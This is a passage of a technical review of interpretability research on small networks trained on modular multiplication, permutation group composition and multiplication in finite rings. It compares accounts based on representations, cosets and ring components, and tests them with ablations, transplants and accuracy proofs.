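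Leaving out zero also makes the result less surprising, because Nguyen's table is then the addition table modulo 112 with the numbers relabeled, and the network receives the numbers only as arbitrary labels. The experiment is a useful check that the earlier analysis of addition carries over, but it couldn't have revealed a method that only multiplication needs.

### The logarithm in earlier work

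*Grokking Modular Polynomials* constructs its weights from waves in logarithm order, and puts the trained MLP's weights in the same order before looking for waves. Nguyen is therefore wrong to say that it made the Tokyo team's mistake of analysing multiplication in the additive basis. Nguyen does acknowledge that the constructed weights contain the logarithm, and is right that the paper doesn't connect this with transformers that use ReLU.

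In the constructed weights, each neuron carries one wave in logarithm order, and together the neurons use all frequencies, so the full range isn't caused by the order in which the residues are listed. The group measured the trained MLP one neuron at a time, which doesn't show how many frequencies it used in total. In McCracken and colleagues' addition experiments, adding a learned embedding to such MLPs cut the number of frequencies from nearly all to a handful. On multiplication, MLPs without an embedding may likewise use nearly all frequencies and transformers only a handful. If so, a dense spectrum in those MLPs reflects the frequencies they use, while in a transformer it results from listing the residues in the wrong order.

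*Emergence in non-neural models* (2024) used the discrete logarithm two years before Nguyen. It describes fully connected networks whose learned features for multiplication and division become block-circulant when reordered by this logarithm. In a circulant block, each row repeats the row above it, shifted by one place. The entries therefore depend only on the difference between two logarithms, a pattern naturally described using waves.

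That study includes an experiment closer to a causal test. Applying a random circulant matrix to the inputs, in logarithm order, made networks learn multiplication modulo 61 much faster. This is evidence that the structure helps training, but it doesn't show that a trained transformer depends on it.

Nguyen's contribution is therefore narrower than the paper suggests, because the logarithm was already known to matter. Nguyen adds the direct comparison of both orders in one transformer and the finding that only a few frequencies are strong.

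### Networks trained with zero and over more seeds

Chen, Hasan and colleagues (2026), in *Multiplication Beyond Groups*, mainly study composite moduli, but they also trained one-layer transformers on multiplication modulo 113 with zero in the table. Across ten seeds, 7 to 13 directions explained 95% of the variance in the embedding. With the non-zero residues in group order, they found the same overall organisation in each seed they plotted, though the strongest frequencies varied. Including zero evidently doesn't force a network to spread its embedding over all frequencies. Chen and colleagues stress that their evidence is only correlational.

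*Learned Structure Shows Up Earlier in the Task's Own Basis* (Sivasankar, 2026) has the largest sample, with 60 two-layer transformers, 20 for each of the primes 59, 97 and 113. For every neuron in the first MLP, Sivasankar averaged the output over all non-zero inputs with the same answer. The resulting list of averages can be put in logarithm order, ordinary order or a random order. An order scores high when many neurons have the same strongest frequency.

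In all 60 networks, the score reached a fixed threshold earlier in logarithm order than in the other orders. Part of this lead exists before training, because untrained networks already score higher in logarithm order. Sivasankar therefore also checked when each score had risen by the same amount above its untrained level. Logarithm order still came first in at least 16 of 20 networks for every prime. In 35 of 39 cases for the primes 59 and 97, the score reached the fixed threshold and stayed there while the network could still answer only the examples it had memorised. This happened in 12 of 20 cases for 113.

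Some of the structure is still visible in the other orders. In an artificial layer where all neurons share one frequency in logarithm order, the score is 1 in that order and typically about 0.35 in ordinary order. This is possible because the score measures agreement between neurons, which can remain even when each neuron's spectrum looks dense.

In the first version of the paper, Sivasankar grouped the inputs to the multiplication network by their sum instead of their product, and so concluded that this early organisation was specific to addition. The current version withdraws that conclusion and makes no causal claim.

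Neither Chen and colleagues nor Sivasankar cites Nguyen, and there seems to be no published reply from the Tokyo team or anyone else. Both papers support the view that logarithm order is right for multiplication. But the dispute began with the Tokyo team's networks, so the most direct way to settle it would be to retrain those networks with the team's public code and measure the same embeddings in both orders.

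## Reading trained weights: permutation groups and three accounts

Waves are enough for multiplication modulo a prime because relabeling the nonzero numbers turns it into addition. Composing permutations requires something more, because the order of the inputs matters. Waves combine by adding angles, and the sum is the same in either order, so a network that used only waves would have to give a∘b and b∘a the same scores.

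Here a∘b means applying a first, then b. In S3, suppose a swaps the first two letters of a string and b swaps the last two. Starting from ABC, a∘b gives BCA and b∘a gives CAB. Apart from the constant one, the only wave in S3 or S5 is the sign representation, which is +1 for both results. To tell them apart, a network needs something like matrices, because the product of two matrices can depend on their order.

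Three teams examined the weights of nearly identical networks trained on such groups and disagreed about whether the networks multiply matrices.

### Composition with matrices

Chughtai and colleagues proposed that networks do with matrices what the addition networks do with waves. They call the method group composition via representations:

1. **Embedding.** The embeddings of a and b contain the entries of the matrices ρ(a) and ρ(b).
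2. **MLP.** The neurons multiply the two matrices, which gives ρ(a)ρ(b) = ρ(a∘b).
3. **Logits.** The output weights for each candidate c contain ρ(c⁻¹). Combining them with ρ(a∘b) gives the character of a∘b∘c⁻¹, which is largest when c is the right answer.

S3 is small enough to do this by hand. Place the three positions at the corners of a triangle, at 0°, 120° and 240° on a circle. Swapping two positions is then a reflection, and moving all three round by one place is a turn through 120 degrees. These reflections and turns form a two-dimensional representation. For the two swaps above, the matrices are:

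| ρ(a) | ρ(b) | ρ(a)ρ(b) | ρ(b)ρ(a) |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5, 0.87 | 1, 0 | −0.5, −0.87 | −0.5, 0.87 |
| 0.87, 0.5 | 0, −1 | 0.87, −0.5 | −0.87, −0.5 |

A point is a row of two coordinates, multiplied by the matrices from left to right. The two products are 120-degree rotations in opposite directions, so they distinguish BCA from CAB.

The character is 2 for the identity, −1 for a turn and 0 for a reflection, which gives these scores for a∘b:

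| Candidate c | a∘b∘c⁻¹ | Two-dimensional character | Sign | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BCA (right) | identity | 2 | 1 | 3 |
| ABC | turn | −1 | 1 | 0 |
| CAB | turn | −1 | 1 | 0 |
| BAC, ACB or CBA | reflection | 0 | −1 | −1 |

The two-dimensional representation is enough to find the answer. Adding the sign, which is not enough by itself, increases the right answer's lead over the next-highest answer from 2 to 3.

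S5 has seven irreducible representations, of dimensions 1, 1, 4, 4, 5, 5 and 6. One of the four-dimensional ones, the standard representation, extends the triangle to five evenly spaced corners, which the permutations rearrange. Its character is the number of positions where a∘b and c agree, minus one, so the right answer scores 4 and an answer that differs from it by one swap scores 2.

### The evidence for matrix multiplication

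Chughtai and colleagues most closely studied an MLP with 128 neurons and separate embeddings for the two inputs. They removed attention because their method doesn't need it. They trained the network on 40% of the S5 table, and it generalised long after memorising its training entries.

Only two representations, the sign and the standard representation, contributed to the network's logits. Their characters explained 84.8% of the variance across all the logits. The embeddings could have used 120 independent directions, one per group element, but used only 17, one for the sign and 16 for the entries of the standard representation's 4-by-4 matrix. Of the 128 neurons, 7 were used only for the sign, 119 were used only for the standard representation, and 2 were always off.

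Chughtai and colleagues then changed the neurons' output and measured the loss. Random guessing would give a loss of 4.79.

| Change to the neurons' output | Loss |
|---|---|
| None | 0.0000024 |
| Replace the relevant parts with exact entries of ρ(a∘b) | 0.0000007 |
| Delete the sign of a∘b | 0.0009 |
| Delete the standard matrix of a∘b | 7.55 |

Deleting the parts that depend on ρ(a) alone or ρ(b) alone made no difference, although they accounted for 77% of the variance in the standard neurons. The matrix of the product accounted for only 11%.

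These results show that the output layer relies on parts of the neurons' activity that vary with ρ(a∘b), but not how the neurons produce those parts. Chughtai and colleagues worked this out completely for the sign. If s and t are the signs of a and b, then |s + t| − |s − t| = 2st, and two ReLU neurons can compute each absolute value. They expected something similar for 4-by-4 matrices but couldn't say what it was, so the central step of the method, multiplying the matrices, remained unexplained.

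### Seven groups and many seeds

Chughtai and colleagues repeated the analysis on seven groups, using MLPs and one-layer transformers, with four seeds for each combination of group and architecture. The groups were S5, the 60 even permutations in S5 (A5), the permutations of six objects (S6), addition modulo 113 and 118, and the rotations and reflections of regular polygons with 59 and 61 sides (D59 and D61).

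On average, a few representations explained at least 93% of the variance in the embeddings and output weights for every group and both architectures. Deleting these representations made the networks worse than random guessing. But the characters explained much less of the logits for the non-commutative groups than for addition:

| Group | MLPs | Transformers |
|---|---|---|
| Addition modulo 113 and 118 | 93–98% | 95–99% |
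| D59 and D61 | 49–57% | 41–68% |
| S5 | 39–85% | 59–73% |
| S6 | 35–64% | 45–66% |
| A5 | 44–51% | 25–63% |

The MLP in the detailed analysis had the highest share of all 40 networks trained on non-commutative groups, so its 84.8% is not typical. Chughtai and colleagues attribute the low shares to the ReLU neurons, which can only approximate matrix multiplication and therefore leave extra terms in the logits.

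Networks that differed only in their random seed used different representations. Over 50 seeds on S5, most MLPs used two representations, usually the sign and the standard one, but some used more. Other networks used the five-dimensional representations or the other four-dimensional one, which is the standard representation multiplied by the sign. No network used the six-dimensional one. All four transformers trained on S5 used the sign representation, two with the standard representation and two with its sign-multiplied version.

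The number of representations also depended on the architecture. The transformers trained on addition modulo 113 used three or four frequencies, whereas the MLPs used 10 to 15. On S6, one transformer used a single five-dimensional representation, while the MLPs used three to five representations each.

Chughtai and colleagues conclude that networks use the same general method but that the representations each one learns are largely arbitrary, so studying one network doesn't reveal which representations another has learned. They had expected networks to learn representations of low dimension, but found this was only a tendency. Dimension also can't explain why the standard representation was more common than its sign-multiplied version, which has the same dimension.

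### Tracking cosets instead

Stander, Yu and colleagues (2023) copied this set-up in *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets* but reached a different conclusion. They trained 128 MLPs on S5 and 100 on S6, and found that nearly every neuron's input took only a few distinct values, which matched the cosets of a subgroup (a smaller group inside the full one).

The 24 permutations in S5 that leave 1 in place form a subgroup. Each of its five cosets contains the permutations that send 1 to the same position. The permutations that leave 5 in place form another subgroup, and its cosets group permutations by which position they send to 5.

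Stander and colleagues give the example of a neuron that checks whether a∘b sends 1 to 5. This happens if a sends 1 to some position k and b sends the same k to 5. The neuron adds one value for a and one for b:

| Position k | Value if a sends 1 to k | Value if b sends k to 5 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | −4 |
| 2 | 2 | −2 |
| 3 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | −2 | 2 |
| 5 | −4 | 4 |

If a sends 1 to 2 and b sends 2 to 5, the values cancel and the neuron stays off. If b sends 4 to 5 instead, the sum is 2 + 2 = 4, and the neuron turns on. Its output weights then lower the scores of all candidates that send 1 to 5, because a∘b does not send 1 to 5.

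The check is incomplete because ReLU turns negative sums into zero. If a sends 1 to 4 and b sends 2 to 5, the sum is −4, so the neuron stays off even though a∘b doesn't send 1 to 5. A second neuron with all the signs reversed fires in these cases. With such checks for all 25 pairs of starting position and destination, the network can eliminate every answer except the right one.

To measure how closely neurons follow cosets, Stander and colleagues added up a neuron's variance within each coset and divided the total by the neuron's overall variance. For each neuron, they searched all subgroups (156 in S5 and 1,455 in S6) for the one with the lowest ratio. The ratio was below 1 for over 99.2% of neurons and below 0.000001 for the vast majority. Removing the neurons that didn't follow cosets left accuracy unchanged in 126 of the 128 S5 networks and lowered it by 1 or 2 percentage points in the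 other two.

In 2022, Power and colleagues had already plotted an S5 network and found clusters that matched cosets. Chughtai and colleagues had also found similar clusters in embeddings, matching cosets of subgroups that changed from run to run.

### Why the logits cannot settle the matter

Stander and colleagues found no evidence of matrix multiplication except for the sign representation. They also argue that most of the evidence offered for it fits a coset explanation equally well, because the number of cosets that a∘b and c share correlates with the character.

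For the standard representation, the match can be exact. If the 25 checks work as perfect switches of equal strength, a candidate loses one point for every position where it differs from a∘b, so its score is the number of agreements minus five. The standard character is the number of agreements minus one. The two methods therefore give the same logits up to a constant, which doesn't affect the network's prediction, so comparing logits with characters can't distinguish between them.

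Other observations do count against the first account. Matrix multiplication doesn't predict that neurons take only a few values that match cosets. The output weights also group neurons by coset. These weights had an average correlation of 0.81 between neurons that track the same coset, and about zero between neurons that track cosets of different but equivalent subgroups, even though such neurons often belong to the same representation.

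Stander and colleagues also changed parts of their networks to test the coset account directly. The following year, Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, repeated these tests on addition modulo 53. Because 53 is prime, this group has no subgroups except the identity alone and the whole group, so its networks can't be using cosets in Stander and colleagues' sense. Each column shows the average accuracy of 128 networks:

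| Change | S5 | Addition modulo 53 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 99.99% | 99.55% |
| Swap the two embeddings | 1% | 4% |
| Reverse the sign of one input's values | 0% | 0% |
| Reverse the signs for both inputs | 100% | 99.69% |
| Replace ReLU with the absolute value | 100% | 99.88% |
| Add noise with an average of +1 | 88% | 50% |
| Add noise with an average of −1 | 98% | 83% |

Stander and colleagues particularly emphasized the absolute value. Replacing ReLU with it cut the S5 networks' average loss from about 0.000002 to less than a trillionth, which they said the matrix account does not predict. But the same change also cut the loss on addition modulo 53, from 0.071 to 0.0045.

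In Wu and colleagues' explanation, which requires neither cosets nor matrix multiplication, the x/2 part of each neuron's output cancels when the output layer adds up the neurons, as in Gromov's construction with ReLU. Only |x|/2 remains, so switching to the absolute value doubles the useful part, which raises the right answer's lead and lowers the loss. All the changes affected the two groups in the same direction, so the tests are consistent with the coset account but are weak evidence for it.

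### Corners and heights

Wu and colleagues argue that both teams found part of the same structure. They kept the findings that each neuron belongs to one representation and that its values are constant on cosets. They then worked out which values the neurons take and how they combine.

Their account starts from a set of vectors that the matrices of a representation only rearrange, which they call a ρ-set. The three corners of the triangle are such a set for the two-dimensional representation of S3, as are the five corners in four-dimensional space for the standard representation of S5. The network uses one direction in that space, and the heights of the five corners along it can be any numbers that add up to zero, such as the 4, 2, 0, −2 and −4 in the coset example.

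There is one neuron for each pair of a starting position i and a destination j (or several that together do the work of one). It compares two heights:

ReLU(height of the position to which a sends i − height of the position that b sends to j)

Its output weights lower the score of every candidate that sends i to j. Stander and colleagues give the example i = 1, j = 5.

A simplified version of Wu and colleagues' proof shows why this always finds the right answer. Write h for the height, a(i) for the position to which a sends i, and b⁻¹(j) for the position that b sends to j. The total penalty on a candidate c is then

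Σ ReLU( h(a(i)) − h(b⁻¹(c(i))) ), summed over the five positions i.

If c = a∘b, the two heights are equal for every i, so the penalty is zero. For any other c, some positions differ, but each height still appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so the five differences add up to zero. If all the heights are different, some of these differences are not zero, so at least one must be positive, and every wrong answer receives a penalty.

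The argument works without the reversed neurons that Stander and colleagues thought necessary, but it requires all 25 neurons to use the same heights, a condition missing from the coset account. If each neuron's heights were set independently, every neuron could follow cosets perfectly while the network as a whole gave wrong answers.

A modified form of the matrix account also holds. The penalty depends on a, b and c only through the permutation a⁻¹∘c∘b⁻¹, and the network computes it as a linear function of that permutation's matrix. Chughtai and colleagues took this function to be the trace, whereas in Wu and colleagues' account it is a different weighted sum of the matrix's entries. The network never has to multiply two matrices as a separate step.

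### What the heights explain

This difference may account for much of the logit variance that the characters left unexplained. The character gives the same score to every answer that differs from the right one by a single swap. With the heights 4, 2, 0, −2 and −4, such an answer receives a penalty of 2, 4, 6 or 8, depending on which two heights the swap exchanges.

Neither paper calculates the effect on the share of variance, but it can be found by averaging over all 120 permutations. For these heights, the character explains only 53% of the variance in the circuit's logits, although the circuit never makes a mistake. Widening the outer gaps raises the share to about 57%.

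Four of the S5 networks in Chughtai and colleagues' comparison used only the sign and standard representations. In three of them, the two characters explained 59% of the logits, close to what this circuit predicts once the sign's contribution is included. In the fourth, which they analyzed in detail, the characters explained 84.8%. Its logits match the character too well for a circuit with one set of heights, so the network may have combined several sets.

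The number of neurons may also explain why networks prefer some representations. A complete circuit needs one neuron for each pair of vectors, so a representation with a large ρ-set is expensive. Wu and colleagues give the sizes in the first three rows of this table, and the other two follow from Stander and colleagues' list of subgroups:

| Representation of S5 | Dimension | Vectors in the smallest set | Neurons needed |
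|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 4 | 5 | 25 |
| One five-dimensional | 5 | 6 | 36 |
| Standard multiplied by sign | 4 | 10 | 100 |
| Other five-dimensional | 5 | 10 | 100 |
| Six-dimensional | 6 | 20 | 400 |

The sign representation needs even fewer neurons, only two if the network also has a bias term. Chughtai and colleagues' MLPs had 128 neurons, too few for a complete six-dimensional circuit, and none of their 50 networks learned one. The table also explains why the standard representation was more common than its sign-multiplied version.

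Two observations fit less well with the idea that networks learn the representations that need the fewest neurons. One of Chughtai and colleagues' MLPs used the sign representation, both four-dimensional representations and one of the five-dimensional ones. Complete circuits for all four would need more than 160 neurons, so at least one circuit must have been incomplete. Chughtai and colleagues also trained MLPs with 32 to 256 neurons and noticed no effect of size on which representations the networks learned. If the idea is right, narrow networks should not have learned the representations that need many neurons. However, they don't report counts for each width, and many of the smaller networks failed to generalise, so a moderate effect could have escaped them.

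### Turning an explanation into a proof

Wu and colleagues test their account by using it to prove that a network is accurate. Like Yip and colleagues in their work on modular addition, they treat a reduction in computation as a sign of understanding.

Their program takes a trained network and a description of it, which assigns each neuron a representation, a set of vectors and a direction. It then calculates a minimum accuracy:

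1. It builds an idealised network that follows the description exactly.
2. It calculates how far the right answer leads every other answer in the idealised network. This lead is the same for all inputs, because the penalty depends only on a⁻¹∘c∘b⁻¹, so running the idealised network on one input is enough.
3. For each pair of inputs, it calculates an upper limit on the difference between the logits of the real and idealised networks.
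4. It counts the pairs for which the lead is greater than this limit. On those pairs, the real network must give the right answer.

A wrong description can lower the guaranteed accuracy, because the idealised network would then differ too much from the real one, but it can't make the guarantee false.

For a group of n elements and a network with m neurons, the time needed grows as m·n², compared with m·n³ for running the network on every input. For S5, the average time was 0.75 seconds instead of 2.20.

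Wu and colleagues applied the program to 100 MLPs trained on S5, which had an average accuracy of 100%. The program guaranteed at least 95% accuracy for 45 of them. Most of the other guarantees were 0%, so the average guarantee was only 50.4%.

Wu and colleagues inspected the networks and found that 45 did not fit their description. Some used different directions for different neurons, and others lacked neurons for some pairs of vectors. The networks with inconsistent directions had a higher loss and larger weights, so they suspect that training had reached a poor solution. The average guarantee was 91.7% among the 55 networks without either fault.

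Wu and colleagues also wrote a program based on the coset account. It couldn't guarantee accuracy above 0% for any network, because the account doesn't fix the neurons' values closely enough to rule out errors. So the coset account is incomplete, but it may still be true. Wu and colleagues had to decide how to turn an informal explanation into a calculation, and they acknowledge that some of their worst-case assumptions may have been too strict.

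Every network examined, including those the program could not handle, had neurons that each belonged to a single representation and followed cosets, so all of these networks would have counted as explained by the standards of the two earlier papers.

### Points still in dispute

No one has shown how the other half of the S5 networks reach the right answer. Wu and colleagues suggest that networks with missing pairs may approximate the full sum with fewer neurons, much as the addition networks approximate an integral, but they haven't tested this.

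It is also unclear how far the account applies to transformers. Stander and colleagues and Wu and colleagues studied only MLPs, with separate embeddings for the left and right inputs. Chughtai and colleagues did include transformers, but their measurements can't distinguish matrix multiplication from cosets or from the circuit with heights. A transformer uses the same embedding for both inputs and could do part of the computation with attention, as some addition networks do.

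The coset account also doesn't explain why each neuron belongs to a single representation. A neuron can follow cosets without doing so, and most subgroups of S5 involve several representations. Stander and colleagues say they cannot explain it, but suspect that training favours solutions in which the right answer leads by a wide margin. *Neural Networks Provably Learn Spectral Representations for Group Composition* (2026) studies how this kind of structure emerges during training for arbitrary finite groups.

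It is also an open question why a network learns some representations and not others. According to *Math for AI safety* (2026), a survey of problems for mathematicians, researchers still find out which ones a network uses only after training it. The survey suggests that a theorem about this choice would have to explain the tables of learned representations that Chughtai and colleagues published. Wu and colleagues' neuron counts partly explain the choice for S5, but they don't predict which representations a network will learn from a particular seed.

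## Reading trained weights: operations without inverses

Group composition via representations scores a candidate answer c by how close a∘b∘c⁻¹ is to the identity, and the addition networks do the same with angles. This method requires every possible answer to have an inverse, but many answers in multiplication modulo 15 don't have one.

Modulo 15, 4·3 = 12, and 12 has no inverse. An inverse would be a number x with 12·x = 1, and multiplying both sides by 5 would give 60·x = 5. But 60 is 0 modulo 15, so this would mean 0 = 5. The same problem appears in the table, where 4·3, 9·3 and 14·3 all equal 12, so the answer and the second factor don't determine the first. Seven of the 15 residues have no inverse, and 161 of the 225 table entries have one of those seven as their answer.

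Ordinary representations, which assign an invertible matrix ρ(a) to each residue a, fail too. Since 0·a = 0, these matrices must satisfy ρ(0)ρ(a) = ρ(0). Cancelling ρ(0) gives ρ(a) = I, the identity matrix, for every a, so every residue has the same matrix.

### Classes with their own identities

Chen and colleagues, whose networks trained modulo 113 came up in the discussion of discrete logarithms, mainly study composite moduli. Their explanation starts by sorting the residues by their greatest common divisor with the modulus:

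| GCD with 15 | Residues | Local identity |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1, 2, 4, 7, 8, 11, 13, 14 | 1 |
| 3 | 3, 6, 9, 12 | 6 |
| 5 | 5, 10 | 10 |
| 15 | 0 | 0 |

Each class is a group with its own identity. In the second row the identity is 6, since multiplying by 6 leaves all four numbers unchanged (6·9 = 54, for example, which is 9 modulo 15). Every number in the row also has a local inverse, which multiplies with it to give 6. The local inverse of 3 is 12, since 3·12 = 36, and 9 is its own local inverse, since 9·9 = 81. Both 36 and 81 are 6 modulo 15.

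The reason is that 3, 6, 9 and 12 leave remainders of 3, 1, 4 and 2 when divided by 5. These are the non-zero residues modulo 5, which form a group under multiplication. All four numbers are divisible by 3, so the remainder modulo 5 is enough to identify each one.

Chen and colleagues propose that a network multiplies in two stages, which they call the monoid extension. (A monoid is a set with an associative operation and an identity element, but not necessarily inverses.)

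1. **Find the class of the answer.** Its common divisor with 15 is the least common multiple of the two inputs' divisors. For 4·3 these are 1 and 3, so the answer is in the class of 3.
2. **Compare the candidates in that class.** The score of c is the character of a·b·c♯, where c♯ is the local inverse of c.

The class of 3 is cyclic, because the powers of 3 run through 3, 9, 12 and 6. We can therefore place 6 at 0° on a circle, 3 at 90°, 9 at 180° and 12 at 270°. A single wave then picks out the answer to 4·3:

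| Candidate c | Local inverse c♯ | 4·3·c♯ | Angle | Cosine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 (right) | 3 | 6 | 0° | 1 |
| 3 | 12 | 9 | 180° | −1 |
| 6 | 6 | 12 | 270° | 0 |
| 9 | 9 | 3 | 90° | 0 |

If the modulus has a squared factor, not every class is a group. Modulo 12, for example, 2 and 10 each have greatest common divisor 2 with 12, but their product, 20, reduces to 8, which has greatest common divisor 4 with 12. The product is outside the class, and further multiplication can't bring it back. Chen and colleagues leave these moduli for future work. About 61% of whole numbers have no squared factor.

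### A transformer trained modulo 165

Chen and colleagues' main example is 165 = 3·5·11, which gives eight classes. They trained the one-layer transformer of Nanda and colleagues on 30% of the table, about 8,170 of 27,225 entries, for 25,000 epochs. It memorised the training entries first and generalised later.

To look for waves, Chen and colleagues again had to put the residues in a suitable order. A residue in the class of 1 has three discrete logarithms rather than one, one each for its remainders modulo 3, 5 and 11, and these logarithms take 2, 4 and 10 different values respectively. In the other classes, at least one remainder is zero and has no logarithm. The researchers arranged each class by its logarithms, measured the waves in the embedding, and then tested how well the characters at the key frequencies predict the logits.

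| GCD with 165 | Residues | Local identity | Key frequencies | Embedding variance explained | Logit variance explained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80 | 1 | 8 of 79 | 97.0% | 71.2% |
| 3 | 40 | 111 | 7 of 39 | 96.8% | 76.5% |
| 5 | 20 | 100 | 5 of 19 | 95.0% | 86.9% |
| 11 | 8 | 121 | 4 of 7 | 99.1% | 86.8% |
| 15 | 10 | 45 | 4 of 9 | 94.3% | 95.2% |
| 33 | 4 | 66 | not reported | not reported | 80.2% |
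| 55 | 2 | 55 | not reported | not reported | 99.4% |
| 165 | 1 | 0 | not reported | not reported | not reported |

The embedding results are clearest in the largest class, where 8 of 79 frequencies explain 97% of the variance. If all frequencies were equally strong, those 8 would explain about 10%. Under the same assumption, 4 of the 7 frequencies in the class of 11 would explain 57%.

The logit results are harder to interpret because the characters explain only 71% of the logit variance in the class that contains almost half of the residues. Chen and colleagues suggest that nonlinear scaling or corrections for particular classes account for the rest.

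The fit also compares only candidates from the right class. Applied to 4·3 modulo 15, it would compare 3, 6, 9 and 12, and would not show how the network rejects the other eleven residues. The 99.4% in the class of 55 is even weaker evidence than it seems, because that class contains only 55 and 110. Any method that scores the correct one higher by a steady margin would fit about as well.

**Attention.** One of the four heads splits its attention between a and b, and the split changes at the class boundaries, so its attention weights form blocks when the residues are in order. The other three heads show finer, checkerboard-like patterns within the classes. The blocks also appeared in networks trained with other seeds and with the moduli 143 and 154.

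Chen and colleagues conclude that the first head helps route each calculation to the right class. They found that the matrix which determines what this head copies has only a few important directions, roughly matching the key frequencies, and they describe it as a filter for the target class. But this matrix is the same for every input, so it can't select different classes for different questions. Only the attention weights change with the input, and they control how much the head copies from a and from b.

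Their experiments without attention give another reason for caution. An MLP that received the two embeddings side by side performed as well as the transformer and generalised sooner. The operation therefore doesn't require attention, although a transformer might still use attention to compute it.

### Eight waves for the whole table

The numbers of key frequencies follow a simple pattern, which suggests that the classes share their waves. Suppose the network uses one frequency for the remainder modulo 3, three for the remainder modulo 5 and four for the remainder modulo 11. Each class can only use the remainders that are not zero:

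| GCD with 165 | Non-zero remainders | Expected key frequencies | Reported |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | modulo 3, 5 and 11 | 1 + 3 + 4 = 8 | 8 |
| 3 | modulo 5 and 11 | 3 + 4 = 7 | 7 |
| 5 | modulo 3 and 11 | 1 + 4 = 5 | 5 |
| 11 | modulo 3 and 5 | 1 + 3 = 4 | 4 |
| 15 | modulo 11 | 4 | 4 |

All five counts match. Chen and colleagues propose something similar, which they call "atomic factorization", and show for one neuron that the classes of 3 and 5 use the same frequencies for the remainder modulo 11. The matching counts suggest that this holds for the whole embedding, but don't prove that the frequencies are the same.

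The number of directions in the embedding also suggests that classes share waves. Across ten seeds, 9 to 11 directions explained 95% of the embedding's variance. If every class had its own waves, the three largest classes, which contain 140 of the 165 residues, would need about 20 directions (8 + 7 + 5).

Sharing waves makes the first stage of the proposed method less necessary. A wave over the logarithms modulo 11 can be zero for every multiple of 11. If we write its cosine and sine as one complex number, its value for a·b is then the product of its values for a and b across the whole table. The same is true of the waves modulo 3 and 5, so a network could do three small multiplications in parallel without first working out which class the answer belongs to.

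A network that multiplies three remainders separately would still look as if it sorted the residues into classes. Whenever a remainder is zero, the waves for that prime disappear, so the embedding and the neurons would change abruptly at the class boundaries. The blocks in the attention weights could have the same cause. Chen and colleagues' measurements can't show whether a network routes its inputs or multiplies the three remainders separately.

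Chen and colleagues' evidence is only correlational, so they plan to delete and transplant parts of the network. Such tests matter because a network can contain information that it doesn't use. In *Represented Is Not Computed*, Darade and Thorat (2026) trained simple models that could read the intermediate results of an arithmetic calculation from a transformer's activity, which made a step-by-step calculation plausible. But they found that the route through the network that controlled the answer did not pass these results to the output.

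### Splitting an algebra into components

Splitting a residue into remainders is an example of a more general method. By the Chinese remainder theorem (*An introduction to the algebra of rings and fields*, 2025), each residue modulo 15 corresponds to a unique pair of residues modulo 3 and 5, and adding or multiplying residues modulo 15 is equivalent to adding or multiplying the parts of their pairs separately. For example, 4 becomes (1, 4) and 3 becomes (0, 3). Multiplying the parts gives (0, 12), which is (0, 2) because 12 is 2 modulo 5, and (0, 2) is the pair for 12, the product of 4 and 3.

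Many algebras split in the same way, including the complex numbers modulo 5. Modulo 5, −1 is 4, and both 2 and 3 have the square 4, so either can take the place of i. Replacing i with 2 and then with 3 turns a + bi into the pair (a + 2b, a + 3b). For example, 1 + i becomes (3, 4) and 2 + 2i becomes (1, 3). Their product is 4i, which becomes (3, 2), and multiplying the pairs entry by entry gives the same result.

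The complex numbers modulo 7, which Notsawo and colleagues used in their comparison of training speed across algebras, don't split, because no residue modulo 7 has the square −1 and so none can replace i. They form a single component in which every non-zero element has an inverse.

The dual numbers, where i² = 0, don't split either, in their case because i is nilpotent, meaning that some power of it is zero. In a finite commutative algebra, the nilpotent elements make up the radical. *Automating the Derivation of Advanced Algorithms in Numerical Linear Algebra* (2026) calls these elements "infinitesimal" and gives the dual numbers as an example. *Mathematics and Efficiency of Song's CVP Hardness Reduction* (2026) explains that an algebra generated by one symbol, like these three, is a product of fields (algebras in which one can divide by anything except zero) exactly when its only nilpotent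 element is zero.

Residues can also be nilpotent. For example, 6·6 = 0 modulo 12, and nonzero nilpotent residues exist whenever the modulus is divisible by the square of a prime. Algebras with a radical therefore closely parallel the moduli that Chen and colleagues leave open.

### Transplanting one component

In *From Groups to Rings* (ICML 2026), Zheng, Li and colleagues tested whether networks keep the components of an algebra separate. They used interchange interventions, which transplant part of a network's activity from one calculation into another.

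Multiplication modulo 15 shows how this works:

1. Run the network on 4·3. The right answer is 12, or (0, 2) as a pair of remainders modulo 3 and 5.
2. Run it on 7·2. The right answer is 14, or (2, 4).
3. Choose the part of the activity that is supposed to carry the remainder modulo 5. Copy it from the second run into the first and let the network finish.
4. Check the answer. If the network keeps the two remainders separate, it should now have (0, 4), which is 9.

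Neither question has the answer 9, so a network is unlikely to output 9 by accident. Interchange intervention accuracy is the share of transplants that produce the predicted answer.

Zheng and colleagues call transplanting a stronger method than deletion. Deleting a part can show that the network depends on it, but many kinds of damage make a network fail, whereas a transplant has to produce one particular new answer. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) notes that a transplant also uses only values that the network reaches on real inputs, while a deletion can leave the network in a state that never otherwise occurs. Todd and colleagues used the same kind of test when they transplanted sets of candidate answers between sequences.

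Zheng and colleagues studied 11 commutative algebras over the residues modulo 2, 3, 5 or 7, six of which have a non-trivial radical. Every network that grokked reached at least 0.97 accuracy, and the match with the components emerged at the same time as the networks generalised.

Zheng and colleagues also looked at wrong answers. Correct answers have every component right, so they don't show whether the components can fail independently. Errors were confined to one component 3.8 times as often as chance would predict. In the example modulo 15, answering 9 instead of 12 would be such an error, because only the remainder modulo 5 is wrong.

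The strength of this result depends on the level of chance. With two components of seven elements each, 12 of the 48 wrong answers differ from the right one in a single component, so chance would be 25% and 3.8 times chance would be 95%. With three components of five elements each, chance would be about 10%, and at 3.8 times chance most errors would still involve more than one component.

One would also expect such errors from the shared waves in the network trained modulo 165. If each prime contributes its own term to the logits, the wrong answers that score closest to the right one match it in all remainders but one, so noise that changes the prediction should usually change just one remainder.

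Zheng and colleagues show, for a range of algebras, that changing one component of a network's activity changes the same component of its answer. Chen and colleagues describe what the activity looks like and where in the network it occurs, but they don't establish whether the answer depends on it. High interchange accuracy doesn't show how a network multiplies within a component, because the accuracy would be just as high whether the network used waves or a memorised table of each component's products.

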